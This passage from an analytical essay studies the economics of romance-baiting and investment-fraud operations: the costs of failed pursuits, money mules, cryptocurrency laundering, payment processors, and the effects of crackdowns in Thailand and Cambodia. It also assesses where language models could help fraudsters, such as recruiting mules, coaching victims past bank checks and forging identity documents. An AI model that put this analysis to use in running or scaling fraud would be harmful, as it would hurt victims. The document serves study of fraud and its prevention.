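Cutting the cost of a failed pursuit tenfold raises the share of viable people pursued to about 80 percent. Fraudsters then gain 2.4 times as many victims but pursue about 11 times as many people, so their success rate falls from roughly one pursuit in five to about one in 22. Most of the additional conversations are therefore with people who never pay. A count of messages or conversations would greatly overstate the growth in harm to victims, although people who only receive the messages also lose time and some of their trust in strangers.

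Even if failures cost nothing, the population contains only 1,000 viable people, about three times as many as the fraud reached at the start. To grow beyond that, the fraud must reach a larger population or turn more people in the existing one into victims. Translation lets it reach a larger population. If people who speak another language are just as easy to defraud, adding 100,000 of them doubles the number of victims.

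Lowering the cost of failed attempts matters more where victims are rarer. If only one person in 1,000 is viable, the fraud initially pursues 4.5 percent of viable people, and a tenfold cut in cost raises this to 34 percent, more than seven times as many. This supports Goregaokar's argument that models make some frauds worth attempting for the first time, since very few people in the general population are viable victims for a scheme aimed at one kind of programmer.

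A lower cost per pursuit also lets newcomers fail more times before they run out of money. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each pursuit and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. The scammer has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 per pursuit, the same budget pays for 5,000 attempts and the chance falls below 1 percent. The scammer also learns from those attempts which people are worth pursuing, but slowly, because 5,000 attempts yield only about five victims.

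### Competition, bans and wariness

Herley's formula describes one scammer facing a fixed population. It also treats the cost of a failure as a single number, although a language model reduces only part of that cost. A romance-baiting company loses the $70 to $100 it paid for a social media identity when the platform closes the account. The scammer accounts that Spokoyny and colleagues talked to had a median age of 60 days, which suggests high turnover. A company that approaches 11 times as many people needs more accounts, and heavier use may get each of them banned sooner. If accounts, phones and advertising make up half the cost of a failure, a language model that makes conversation free only halves that cost, and the number of victims rises by 44 percent instead of 137 percent.

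Competition could reduce the gain further. Suppose that five groups work the same population, that each catches 34 percent of viable people independently of the others, and that a victim can pay only once. Together the groups reach 87 percent of viable people. If cheaper failures raise each group's share to 80 percent, the groups together reach almost everyone viable, but total victims rise by only about 14 percent. In practice, groups look for similar signs, so they probably pursue many of the same people and miss the same ones. If their targets overlapped completely, the total would rise by the full factor of 2.4. Cheap conversation could therefore increase total fraud much less than it increases any one group's fraud, but estimating the difference requires knowing how far the groups' targets overlap.

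The number of scammers who contacted the 37 personas shows that many accounts pursue the same people, although one organization may run hundreds of accounts. The Scam Empire leak also contains a sign that the supply of worthwhile victims gets depleted. Qurium found that the recovery team had little success with people who had already been defrauded, because these victims had no money left and had become more suspicious.

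Scammers also lose time to people who are pretending to be victims, including other scammers. Some Nigerian scammers open with a codeword, "alaye", to find out whether they are talking to another scammer. In a fifth of the conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues analysed, the scammer asked for a selfie, often to check that the target was real. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment services typically came up only after about 75 messages, so a decoy can waste many hours of a scammer's time. Herley proposed flooding scammers with false prospects, and language models have made this cheap: the models behind all the personas cost the researchers about $2 a day at peak use. But decoys do the most damage to organizations that rely on people to write, because an organization with cheap models of its own would lose very little on each decoy.

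Wariness lowers the victim density, and the results are very sensitive to that density. If it halves while the cost of a failure falls to a tenth, the number of victims barely changes, from 338 to 340. So far, reported losses show no sign of such a decline in density. Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026) cites US government figures in which reported losses to scams that began on social media rose from $0.26 billion in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. However, people may have become more willing to report losses, and a few large losses strongly affect the total. People may also have grown warier while scammers reached far more of them.

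Models could also raise the density of viable victims by persuading people who would have turned down a human scammer. Doubling the density would add 977 victims, while cutting the cost of failures tenfold would add 803. The best evidence that models could raise it is the seven-day trust experiment, which did not involve money. Better persuasion also would not make a person without savings viable. An increase in density is therefore the most important effect still unmeasured, and a model that only makes conversation cheaper could do considerably less harm than one that also persuades better.

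### When victims are the limit

Investment-fraud call centres are probably the operations closest to being limited by the supply of victims. They pay affiliates a tenth or more of their takings, which is strong evidence by the price test, even if part of the money covers advertising costs and part reflects the bargaining power of a few large suppliers. Employees called new registrants within a day, and often within minutes during business hours, so there is little sign of a backlog of interested people waiting for a free employee. Calling quickly is also useful because interest fades, though. The recovery team looks like a response to a shortage of prospects, since a centre with plenty of new ones would have less reason to spend time on people it knew to be short of money.

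A call centre can also persuade more of the prospects it buys to deposit. Raising the conversion rate from 7 to 10 percent would produce 43 percent more depositors from the same registrations. Better selling therefore partly substitutes for more advertising, and a voice model that sold better than junior employees would ease the shortage of victims as well as that of fluent speakers. Affiliates would also gain, because they earn a commission on every deposit.

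In fraud by text, scammers seem to have found prospects much more easily than the time to pursue them. When Pitumpe and Rahmati stopped replying after obtaining a payment address, 89 percent of the scammers gave up within a day. Scammers with few other prospects would presumably have tried harder to win back someone who had just asked where to send money, though some may have realized that they were talking to researchers. Koorimannil's 50,000 contacts in a month also suggest that prospects were easy to find.

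Language models change this balance by lowering the cost of talking to each potential victim. In the invented organization, automating the conversations would remove the limit of 30 frauds a month and raise the limit of 50 set by leads, because it would become worthwhile to pursue people who didn't justify a worker's time. If each failure cost a tenth as much and density stayed the same, the same population would support about 119 frauds a month. The organization would reach its limits on receiving accounts, at 35, and closers, at 40, long before it ran out of people to defraud. Victims would become the limit only if it overcame both of those limits, or if bans, rivals and wariness cut the supply of victims by about 70 percent.

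## Collecting the money: reversible payments, money mules and cryptocurrency

The invented organization runs out of receiving accounts first once conversation takes little effort. Whether a real one does too depends largely on how its victims pay. Banks can reverse some payments days after they arrive, and the money is worth little to a thief until that risk has passed.

### Why a password is not enough

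Account-takeover groups have the most trouble with reversals, because the account holder never agreed to the payment and will dispute it. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that a shortage of money mules limited theft from US bank customers, while stolen passwords were plentiful.

Florêncio and Herley start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers to $50. Most banks go further and refund the whole loss. Suppose anyone with a password could send money out of an account and nobody could trace or reverse the transfer. A dishonest customer could send her savings to a second account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds if this were easy. Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse almost any transfer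 that requires only a password. A bank could absorb occasional losses, but irreversible theft by password cannot be easy on a large scale. For payments they cannot reverse, such as cash withdrawals, banks demand something harder to deny later, such as a card and PIN used in front of a camera.

Taking small sums to avoid notice doesn't solve the thief's problem. To steal $10,000 in transfers of $10, he needs 1,000 of them to go unnoticed. If the customer notices each one with probability *p*, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is above one half only if *p* is below about 0.07 percent.

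A thief could also open a receiving account in a false name. But US banks asked new customers to show government identification, give a Social Security number and visit a branch, and they quickly froze accounts that received fraudulent transfers. If each account lasted for five transfers, the thief would need a new one for every five passwords he used.

Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who already have accounts. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 from a bank customer's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which requires a signature and doesn't allow reversals. When the customer reports the theft, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

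| | Before the bank discovers the theft | After the refund and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief gains exactly what the mule loses. The thief uses the stolen password only to make the mule believe there is money to forward. If the mule has no money left to recover, one of the banks bears the loss.

### How good the evidence for a mule shortage is

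The number of transfers a group can receive each month is the number of new mules it finds, multiplied by the number of transfers each can accept before a bank freezes the account. Brian Krebs, a journalist who says he has interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most received only one transfer, of slightly less than $10,000. Florêncio and Herley compare this with the supply of stolen passwords. Researchers found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days in a single botnet, a network of infected computers, or about 300,000 a year. Using them all would have required about 300,000 mules, at one transfer each.

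Florêncio and Herley also quote a report in which Cisco, a network equipment company, said there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. That ratio is weaker evidence than the rate at which one botnet collected new passwords, because it counts stockpiled passwords, many of them for accounts that hold little money.

The prices of stolen passwords support the same conclusion. Sellers asked for at most about 5 percent of the money in an account, and Florêncio and Herley infer that the person who empties it receives the other 95 percent. This overstates his share, because he also pays for passwords that he cannot use. If he emptied one account in ten, passwords at 5 percent of the balance would cost him half of what he stole. But some sellers asked for far less. One offered access to accounts holding $10 million for $500, which would be cheap even if the buyer could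 empty only one in 100. Florêncio and Herley stress that these are asking prices in markets full of cheats, so the goods may have been worthless.

Florêncio and Herley also list five thefts from small organizations, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. These cases show that banks can reverse large transfers, but they don't show how often banks do so for consumers, because Regulation E does not protect businesses. Florêncio and Herley consider banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. It is closely tied to the mule shortage, because when banks freeze accounts sooner, thieves can make fewer transfers through each mule.

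There is good evidence that mules were the binding constraint on account takeover in the United States around 2010. But the newest cases are from 2011, and Florêncio and Herley make no claim about other countries or other kinds of account. Mules seem to have been scarce in Europe too, since phishing groups there recruited bank employees to raise withdrawal limits.

A later study suggests strong demand for help with cash-out but offers limited evidence about mules. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) examined eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. Of the listings meant for criminal businesses, 84 percent were for cash-out, and these brought in $7.9 million, 93 percent of the revenue. Most of this came from stolen card details, which a buyer still had to turn into money. Criminals may also have arranged mules elsewhere, since handing a stranger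 thousands of dollars requires more trust than buying a list of card numbers.

### Who becomes a mule

Leukfeldt and Kleemans (2019), in *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention*, studied 14 Dutch police investigations into phishing and banking malware from 2004 to 2014. They analysed interrogations of 112 mules who admitted helping. At least 40 were still at school or university, 35 were out of work and on benefits, and 58 said they were in debt. Some gave a recruiter their bank card and PIN, including one who reasoned that he had no money in the account anyway.

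In 13 of the 14 investigations, recruiters found mules through people they already knew, from their neighbourhoods, schools or sports clubs. This is slower than stealing passwords, but knowing the mules probably protects the group, because a mule who keeps the money has to face the recruiter afterwards. Local recruitment could still produce hundreds of mules for one network, but it seems much less likely to produce 300,000 a year.

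The remaining network sent mass emails offering jobs at a supposed financial company. One recruit, who was a police agent, was to receive €9,447, keep €473 (5 percent) and send the rest to two people in Russia. Dutch police may find local recruiters more easily than foreign ones, so online recruitment could be more common than one case in 14. Documented, a New York news outlet, reports that recruiters also find mules through encrypted messaging apps and the dark web.

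### When the victim makes the payment

A mule who believes in the fake job is tricked into sending an irreversible payment to a criminal, so Florêncio and Herley's mule is already a victim of authorized payment fraud, with the stolen account as the bait. A romance-baiting company uses a fake investment as bait instead. If the victim pays in a form that nobody can reverse, the company doesn't need a stolen account or a mule to receive the first payment.

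Scammers can collect the money in cryptocurrency. The scammer tells the victim to open an account at a well-known exchange, a company where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency. The victim passes the identity checks with genuine documents, buys the currency and sends it to an address that belongs to the scammer. No bank can reverse that transfer. Some exchanges and issuers of cryptocurrency can freeze the money, but only if they learn of the fraud before the scammer moves it out of their reach.

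Griffin and Mei's *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* describes a man of about 60 who lost his retirement savings of about $465,000 in this way. A thief who had stolen his bank password would have needed about 47 mules, each receiving slightly less than $10,000, to take the same amount.

A victim who authorized a bank transfer has a weaker claim to a refund than one whose password was stolen, unless reimbursement rules cover the payment. But the receiving bank can freeze whatever remains in the account, so groups that collect by bank transfer still need accounts in other people's names and have to empty them quickly.

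### What it costs to move money on a blockchain

Griffin and Mei measured the cost of moving stolen cryptocurrency on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains (public records of cryptocurrency transactions). They began with 4,512 addresses that victims and investigators had linked to romance-baiting. They followed the money from each address for up to five steps, stopping earlier if it reached an exchange or other known service, or an address too busy to belong to an ordinary user.

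Exchanges give each customer one or more deposit addresses. Griffin and Mei assumed that an address receiving more than $100,000 belonged to the scammers, because they were unlikely to send that much to a victim. They then added other deposit addresses that the same senders had used, and counted all the money these addresses received. It averaged $27.8 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. Stricter and looser criteria gave estimates between $16.9 billion and $33.8 billion a year.

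The scammers paid $9.9 million in network fees and lost $3.2 million swapping one cryptocurrency for another. This $13.1 million was 0.33 percent of the $4 billion that reached the large deposit addresses in the original trace. An earlier draft put it at 0.87 percent. Neither figure includes payments to launderers, money lost to seizures or the cost of turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

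Taylor Monahan, a blockchain investigator at the wallet company MetaMask, disputed the draft's total of more than $75 billion. According to Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B ‘pig butchering’ report*, she suspected it was too high by "a few orders of magnitude", because Griffin and Mei had counted some money more than once and mistaken brokers' addresses for scammers' own. Griffin and Mei acknowledge both risks in the newer version, but varying the criteria doesn't remove the double counting. Still, Monahan's estimate of the error seems too large, because three exchanges alone sent about $1.4 billion directly to the reported addresses, and many victims never report an address. The yearly total is best treated as the money passing through the scammers' and their brokers' accounts, which could be several times what victims lost.

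The finding that fees are low doesn't depend much on this dispute. If only a quarter of the $4 billion were scam money and all the fees were charged on that quarter, they would come to 1.3 percent of it.

One cryptocurrency account can also replace many mules. Before adding the linked addresses, Griffin and Mei counted 4,479 large deposit addresses that received $31.3 billion over five years, an average of about $7 million each. A bank mule was worth less than $10,000. Even if the total were a hundred times too high, each address would have received an average of about $70,000. Exchanges are supposed to check their customers' identities, so a company that cashes out there still needs accounts in somebody's name, but far fewer of them.

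### Launderers for hire

A fraud company that does not want to manage these accounts can hire launderers. *Moving Bricks*, published in Global China Pulse, describes a visit to a business that arranged such deals from a dozen hotel rooms above a casino in Sihanoukville, Cambodia. For a commission, its staff matched clients with people who supplied accounts, mostly by typing messages on Telegram.

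The client has to trust the launderer not to keep the money. Guarantee marketplaces reduce this risk by holding deposits from merchants, which they can use to compensate cheated clients. According to RUSI, all payments on these markets are in Tether, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Infosecurity Magazine reported that most merchants on Huione Guarantee were launderers, citing research by the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. Tudou Guarantee, a market in which Huione had a large stake, handled $14.6 billion before it closed. By RUSI's figures, a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, has handled $21 billion in total and $35 million a day in 2026, or nearly $13 billion a year. These totals also cover other goods and services, and they count the same money again each time it changes hands in the market.

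In a report that Asia Times republished, Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, found that Chinese-language laundering networks received $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion in laundering it identified. They handled only a little over 10 percent of the proceeds of romance-baiting, which means much of that money must take other routes or pass through launderers whom nobody has identified. Chainalysis can count only the addresses it knows, and its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency received in 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

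The marketplace deposit protects a client whose launderer runs off, but a freeze is a separate risk. Some launderers pass that risk on to the people who rent out their accounts. In the advertisements Chainalysis examined, recruiters warned these people that they would bear all legal consequences and financial losses if the authorities intervened. Their position is much like that of the mule who lost $8,100, except that recruiters have told them about the risk.

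The meaning of a commission depends on who bears this risk. Suppose a launderer charges 15 percent on payments of $20,000 and banks freeze one payment in ten. If the launderer guarantees delivery, the fraud company receives $17,000 per payment and the launderer keeps an average of $1,000 after covering the frozen ones. If the fraud company bears the loss, it receives an average of $15,300, so its real cost is 23.5 percent. A high commission may therefore be insurance against freezes and need not mean that accounts are scarce.

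Launderers charge more when the money is more likely to be frozen. A 2025 *New York Times* investigation of Huione, reprinted in the *NZ Herald*, explains that they charge more for money from scammers who impersonate officials, because the victims are more likely to call the police or alert their banks. Another copy, Talk With Rattan's *The Scammers Manual* (2025), reports charges of up to 60 percent in China, where the police have arrested thousands of people and frozen large sums. Talk With Rattan's *Takeaways From Our Money Laundering Investigation* (2025) reports that for laundering in the United States, the intermediary took about 15 percent and paid the account owners out of that share.

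If fast reporting makes laundering expensive, the trust stage of romance-baiting should make it cheaper, because a victim who sees a growing balance on a fake website has no reason to call the bank for weeks, and by then the money has gone. Good conversation can therefore partly make up for poor cash-out, since a company that keeps its victims calm for longer can use slower or less reliable accounts.

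### The call centres' payment processors

The investment-fraud call centres in the Scam Empire leak collected much of their money through banks. Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues (2025), in *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims’ Money*, found that outside "payment service providers" charged the call centres 10 to 17 percent for this service. Most of these providers were unlicensed and apparently not real companies. They supplied invoices for goods that did not exist and accounts belonging to companies whose owners on paper seemed to be stand-ins.

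When a British tradesman agreed to invest £7,000, an employee in Tbilisi asked her finance department for payment details. The department contacted a provider called Bankio, which produced an invoice within a minute of accepting the job. The whole exchange took nine minutes, and the victim paid the same day.

One provider, Britain Local, charged 13 percent and earned at least $650,000 in about eight months, which implies that it handled about $5 million. Another system, LWires, moved €4.9 million from 600 people through at least 13 companies and 18 bank accounts in less than two years. Each account received about €270,000 on average, far more than a typical mule could receive. A company account can presumably take larger and more frequent payments without looking suspicious. The victims had also authorized these transfers and did not dispute them at once.

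The leak does not show whether the provider or the call centre bore the loss when a bank froze money. Some losses formally fell on the owners. In February 2025, a London judge ordered several defendants to pay one victim more than £4 million. Two of the companies named belonged to a 70-year-old man who appeared to be a stand-in. He denied any part in investment scams.

Cash-out looks like a considerable expense for these call centres, but not a hard limit. The fee, 10 to 17 percent of takings, is about as large as affiliate commissions. The centres' spreadsheets named hundreds of providers, banks and exchanges, and new providers regularly offered their services on Telegram. Individual routes often failed, with providers warning the centres to stop using particular accounts, but the centres could usually switch to another route.

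### Cash-out's share of the takings

The charges are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the work. The table shows each charge on a $20,000 payment, the size of a fraud in the invented organization.

| Route | Charge | On $20,000 | Who bears a freeze or seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers and swaps on Ethereum | 0.33% | $66 | The fraud company |
| Mule in the Dutch email scheme | 5% | $1,000 | The mule or a bank |
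| Call centres' payment processors | 10–17% | $2,000–$3,400 | Unclear |
| Intermediary for accounts in the US | About 15% | $3,000 | Unclear |
| Sale of openly tainted cryptocurrency | 10–20% | $2,000–$4,000 | The buyer |
| Laundering in China | Up to 60% | Up to $12,000 | Unclear |

The fifth row comes from what Chainalysis calls "Black U" services, which openly sell cryptocurrency from thefts and scams, sometimes at 10 to 20 percent below the normal rate. The discount compensates buyers for the risk of seizure or prosecution. A company that sells its takings this way pays about as much as a call centre pays for bank transfers. Cryptocurrency is much cheaper only for a company that can sell it through its own exchange account at close to the market price. The cost therefore ranges from less than 1 percent to about 20 percent, depending on who is willing to be the last named owner of the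 money.

No comparable rate is available for cards. Van Wegberg and colleagues report what sellers charged for stolen card details, typically about $15 per listing, but that price doesn't cover collecting money with them. A cardholder can usually dispute a payment, and the card company then takes the money back from the merchant. Whoever supplies the merchant account has the same role as a mule and will want to be paid for that risk, so cards are unlikely to be cheap for large sums. Cards are better suited to a small first deposit, which a victim is less likely to dispute while the investment still seems to be growing.

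Even if launderers took 60 percent, a fraud company would keep $8,000 of the $20,000. This suggests that cash-out is a rising cost in most authorized payment fraud, whereas in account takeover the shortage of mules came closer to capping the fraud. But cheaper conversation weakens the case that cash-out doesn't limit authorized payment fraud. Many companies might then need more accounts at once, and today's commissions are a poor guide to what launderers would charge.

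### What language models can take over

Launderers have already automated part of the work with ordinary software. At some Black U services, a customer enters an amount and a destination address, and the system makes the swap. In late 2025 these services cleared very large transactions in 1.6 minutes on average. Chainalysis found that they took 236 days to handle their first $1 billion, while money mule networks took 1,277. The difference may partly reflect when each service started, since a later one enters a larger market. But it also fits Chainalysis's other evidence that mule networks still depend on people who process payments by hand from their own accounts.

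Language models could do much of the office work for these networks. The staff above the casino in Sihanoukville spent their days matching requests with accounts. A model could read the requests, find a suitable account and answer the client, which would lower the intermediary's costs but would not increase the supply of accounts.

Recruiting mules is a more promising use of language models because it is largely conversation. A model could answer questions about a fake job in any language and reassure people who hesitate. At the price of the cheap model, a month of conversation with one person costs about 80 cents. Even if only one person in 1,000 lent an account, the messages would cost less than $800 per mule, not counting the cost of finding those people, and the account might receive nearly $10,000.

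But the main obstacle seems to have been finding suitable mules, not writing to them. The Dutch email scheme needed only a few standard messages and a contract, but its operators still had to find people who would accept the offer, had usable accounts and would forward the money instead of keeping it. A model can persuade more people to accept, but it can't replace the personal ties that discourage a mule from stealing, and it has no sure way to recognize a police agent. Since banks close accounts after a few bad transfers, recruiting more mules would also use up the supply of willing people faster.

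Forged identity evidence could have a larger effect, because it would let a company open accounts without recruiting anyone. Florêncio and Herley thought this was too difficult at scale, partly because a new customer had to visit a branch. Many banks and exchanges now accept customers online, where they see only images and video. The criminal network near Poipet used ChatGPT to forge documents, and Elliptic found face-changing software on sale at Huione Guarantee. Neither example shows that the forgeries were good enough to open an account, and there is little public evidence on how often generated forgeries work.

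Opening more accounts with forged documents may not proportionally increase a fraud operation's capacity to move money. Banks can also check applications against other records and monitor accounts after they open. If the operation opened twice as many accounts but banks froze each one after half as many transfers, it could make only as many transfers as before.

Models are well suited to preparing victims for their bank's questions. The employee in Tbilisi stayed on the phone with the British tradesman and told him how to explain the payment. A model could coach many victims this way at once, and could keep reassuring them afterwards so that they take longer to report the fraud. This may be the most useful thing a model can do for cash-out, because fraudsters could use each existing account for longer.

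Coaching victims works only if the bank's decision depends on what they say. One woman in Britain paid £5,000 before her bank blocked further payments. The call centre sent her three false invoices to justify the blocked payments, but the bank still refused them. She paid another £22,000 only after the centre gave her details of other receiving accounts.

Some of the remaining work is physical. Launderers in the Chainalysis study withdraw money from cash machines and meet customers to exchange cash. One warned that short-notice requests depended on mules or other staff being available, and charged an extra 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, for long journeys. That fee would take about a fifth of the money from a $20,000 fraud, so a company has reason to pool the money from several victims before paying anyone to travel with it.

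## What happened when one limit was tightened or relaxed

Since early 2025, Asian governments have cut power to scam compounds, emptied many of them and frozen hundreds of thousands of mule accounts. Two large guarantee marketplaces have closed. Over the same period, fraud organizations have gained access to much better language models. Each change affected some steps of a fraud more than others, so comparing how much money fraud organizations took before and after each one can help show which steps matter.

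Most of these changes tightened a limit, so a fall in takings shows only that the companies had too little spare capacity at that step. Language models would be a better test because they relax the limit on conversation, but the data on their effect are the weakest.

### Power cuts on the Thai border

On 5 February 2025, Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to areas of Myanmar where it suspected scam companies operated. A deputy prime minister said the aim was to protect Thais from call-centre gangs (Fortune, 2025), so reports from Thai victims are the obvious place to look for an effect.

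These reports fell quickly. Khaosod English's *Thai Scam Cases Drop 20% But 10,000+ Scammers Still Active* (2025) gives 31,159 online-crime cases for January and 25,487 from 5 February to 17 March, which officials called a fall of about 20 percent. The first period lasted 31 days and the second 41, so cases per day fell by 38 percent, from about 1,005 to 622. The daily fall was smaller if the second count ended some days before officials announced it. Official figures for call-centre fraud alone disagree more. One shows a fall of 67 percent, while The Nation's *Call centre scams significantly decrease a month after Thailand cuts power* (2025) reports a fall of 30 percent in the first month.

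How much money the cut saved is less clear. Bangkok Post's *Call-scam losses halved to B50m a day, digital minister says* reports that losses fell from 100 million baht a day to under 50 million (about $1.5 million). They had already dropped to between 60 and 70 million after a complaints hotline opened in November 2023, so the cut can explain a fall of only about a quarter. Bangkok Post's *Scam losses fall by B200m* reports that victims who called the hotline lost 200 million baht less in February than in January. February was three days shorter, which would account for 195 million of the difference at 65 million baht a day.

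The cut probably did reduce call scams for some weeks, because a caller who poses as an official can collect money the same day and loses that income when the power is out. Any effect on romance-baiting would have appeared months later. The result is little evidence about the effect of losing workers, because the companies lost power and connections while some 7,000 people were leaving the compounds. A temporary shortage of usable sites would explain it at least as well as a shortage of workers.

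The effect also seems to have worn off. Thai police put losses in autumn 2025 at 70 to 80 million baht a day. If they measured losses the same way the minister did, Thais were then losing more than before the cut.

### A year of raids in Cambodia

Cambodia's campaign lasted longer and removed more people. Between July 2025 and 20 August 2026, authorities raided 624 sites, detained nearly 30,000 suspects and deported 58,266 foreigners, according to official figures in ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). If most of those deported were scam workers, Cambodia removed up to a fifth of the 300,000 people OHCHR counts in the industry.

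The raids emptied many buildings, though the Cambodian government's claim that no compounds remain is hard to believe. *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026) describes whole floors of luxury towers deserted. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese anti-trafficking group, told the Associated Press that calls from trafficked people had fallen drastically but not stopped.

By contrast, Amnesty's count of operating compounds rose from 53 to 86 in the year to April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). This is weak evidence of growth, because Amnesty had listed another 45 suspicious sites in its earlier count and may have since confirmed some of them. It also saw signs that large compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some of them in residential areas, which would raise the number of sites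 without adding workers.

Takings rose in 2025, but most of the available totals cover only the first half of the campaign. The US Justice Department says reported cybercrime losses grew by 26 percent that year to more than $20 billion, including $7.2 billion from cryptocurrency investment fraud. Chainalysis, as republished by Asia Times, found at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency scam payments in its first count for 2025, compared with $9.9 billion in its first count for 2024. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) gives an estimate of up to $114.1 billion for losses across East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 (UNODC, 2024), but that estimate covered fewer countries, so the difference between the two does not measure growth.

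None of these totals can show the effect of the later raids, because victims of romance-baiting often pay months after the first message, and 2027 will be the first full year without many of the Cambodian compounds.

The companies' next moves are better documented. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes bosses who moved to hotels and apartments in Cambodia and then to countries as far away as Croatia and Nigeria. In Sri Lanka, police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. One group rented a hotel in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa in June 2026 and brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. Police charged 89 people that October and estimated that the group had taken nearly $2 million in at most five months, or about $22,000 for each person charged.

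Starting again is also cheap. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam could be set up for less than $4,000 by using second-hand phones and buying scripts, data and laundering services on Telegram. The compound in Bavet said it had paid more than that for one worker.

The raids may even have made workers easier to find. They left thousands of people stranded in Cambodia without money or papers, and many of them already knew how to run a scam. Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group that studies trafficking, has seen more people post CVs on Telegram that list the languages they speak and the size of the scam teams they managed. But some companies now turn such people away. A manager quoted in The Nation's *Korean report* said his company in Thailand rejected anyone who had travelled to Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia, because Thai immigration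 watches those travellers.

It is unknown whether the price of workers rose. Before the raids, VOD English found 125 advertisements that appeared to offer trafficked people for sale, some for as little as $2,000, but nobody has published comparable figures since. Ugandan survivors mentioned large joining bonuses for returnees who agreed to work in Madagascar. This could mean that experienced workers were scarce there, or only that people who are free to refuse have to be paid to move.

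There is little sign that companies replaced the lost workers with models. They kept advertising jobs, and willing recruits seem to be filling more of them. An advertisement from October 2026 offered a woman $4,000 to $5,000 a month to work in Pakistan, apparently making video calls to victims.

The raids suggest that companies can replace conversation workers within months if their managers remain free and can still get money out. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told Le that the police had arrested forced labourers and left most of the owners alone. Arresting the managers and closers would have tested a different limit, which may be harder to get around.

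### One week a year without staff

Much of the industry also stops work on its own once a year. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), prepared for a US Senate committee, presents Chainalysis data on payments to romance-baiting operations. After adjustment for trend and season, daily payments have dropped notably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022.

Most of the money that arrives in a given week comes from relationships that began weeks or months earlier, so if only the conversation workers took a holiday, takings should barely change at first. A drop within days suggests that the missing people work nearer the payment stage, for example as closers or launderers. Takings could also drop because Chinese-speaking victims are busy with their own families. Some victims may also pay a week later, in which case the companies lose nothing.

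The holiday comes every year, so it could become a test of automation. If models took over closing as well as conversation, and software handled the laundering, the holiday drop should shrink.

### Closing the marketplaces

In May 2025, the US Treasury moved to cut Huione off from the American financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of its channels. Transactions on Huione Guarantee fell by nearly 100 percent, according to *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee. It had prepared for this by buying a 30 percent stake in Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Tudou's activity later fell by about 74 percent, and it closed in January 2026, after the arrest of Chen Zhi, a businessman whom US prosecutors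 accuse of running scam compounds.

Xinbi gained the business that the other markets lost. Telegram had banned its channels too, but Xinbi opened new ones, and its daily inflows nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December 2025. It also prepared a backup on another messaging app and launched its own wallet service. Telegram then told RUSI's commentator that it had decided to stop prohibiting such markets.

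Xinbi handled $35 million a day in 2026, more than Huione Guarantee's lifetime average. That average was about $21 million a day if Huione's $31 billion came in over about four years, although its last year was probably well above that. TRM Labs also found that smaller markets took a growing share.

These closures are good evidence that no single marketplace limits fraud, but much weaker evidence about the supply of launderers, who kept their bank accounts, wallets and customers. Burns Koven found that most merchants already advertised on several platforms and continued largely uninterrupted. The number of active wallets in Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful a few years earlier to nearly 1,800 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

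Administrators on the replacement platforms complained of overwhelming workloads and warned that service would get slower and worse. If the closures had made laundering scarce for longer, launderers could have charged more. A monthly record of their commissions before and after May 2025 would show whether they did, and the advertisements on Telegram probably contain the data for one.

### Freezing the accounts

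Thailand has targeted the mule accounts themselves, but its first attempt did not visibly help. Banks and agencies froze almost 200,000 of them between March 2023 and April 2024, yet an assistant governor of the central bank told the Bangkok Post that the situation was getting worse. She explained that Thais had reported about 300,000 frauds in two years, each normally involving five mule accounts. If fraudsters used each account for only one victim, they had gone through 1.5 million accounts, and banks and agencies had frozen about one in eight.

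In a much larger campaign that began in late 2025, police arrested more than 300 suspects in November and identified 55 recruiters of mules, according to The Nation's *Police crackdown on ‘mule accounts’ aims to cut off 100-billion-baht scam network* (2025). They also closed a "mule farm", where people let recruiters scan their faces to open accounts. By May 2026 the authorities had listed 3.56 million suspect accounts, but had frozen and begun prosecutions over only about 829,000 of them. In Thairath Online's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026), police said that six months of the campaign had cut losses from 70–80 million baht a day to 40–50 million, or by about 40 percent.

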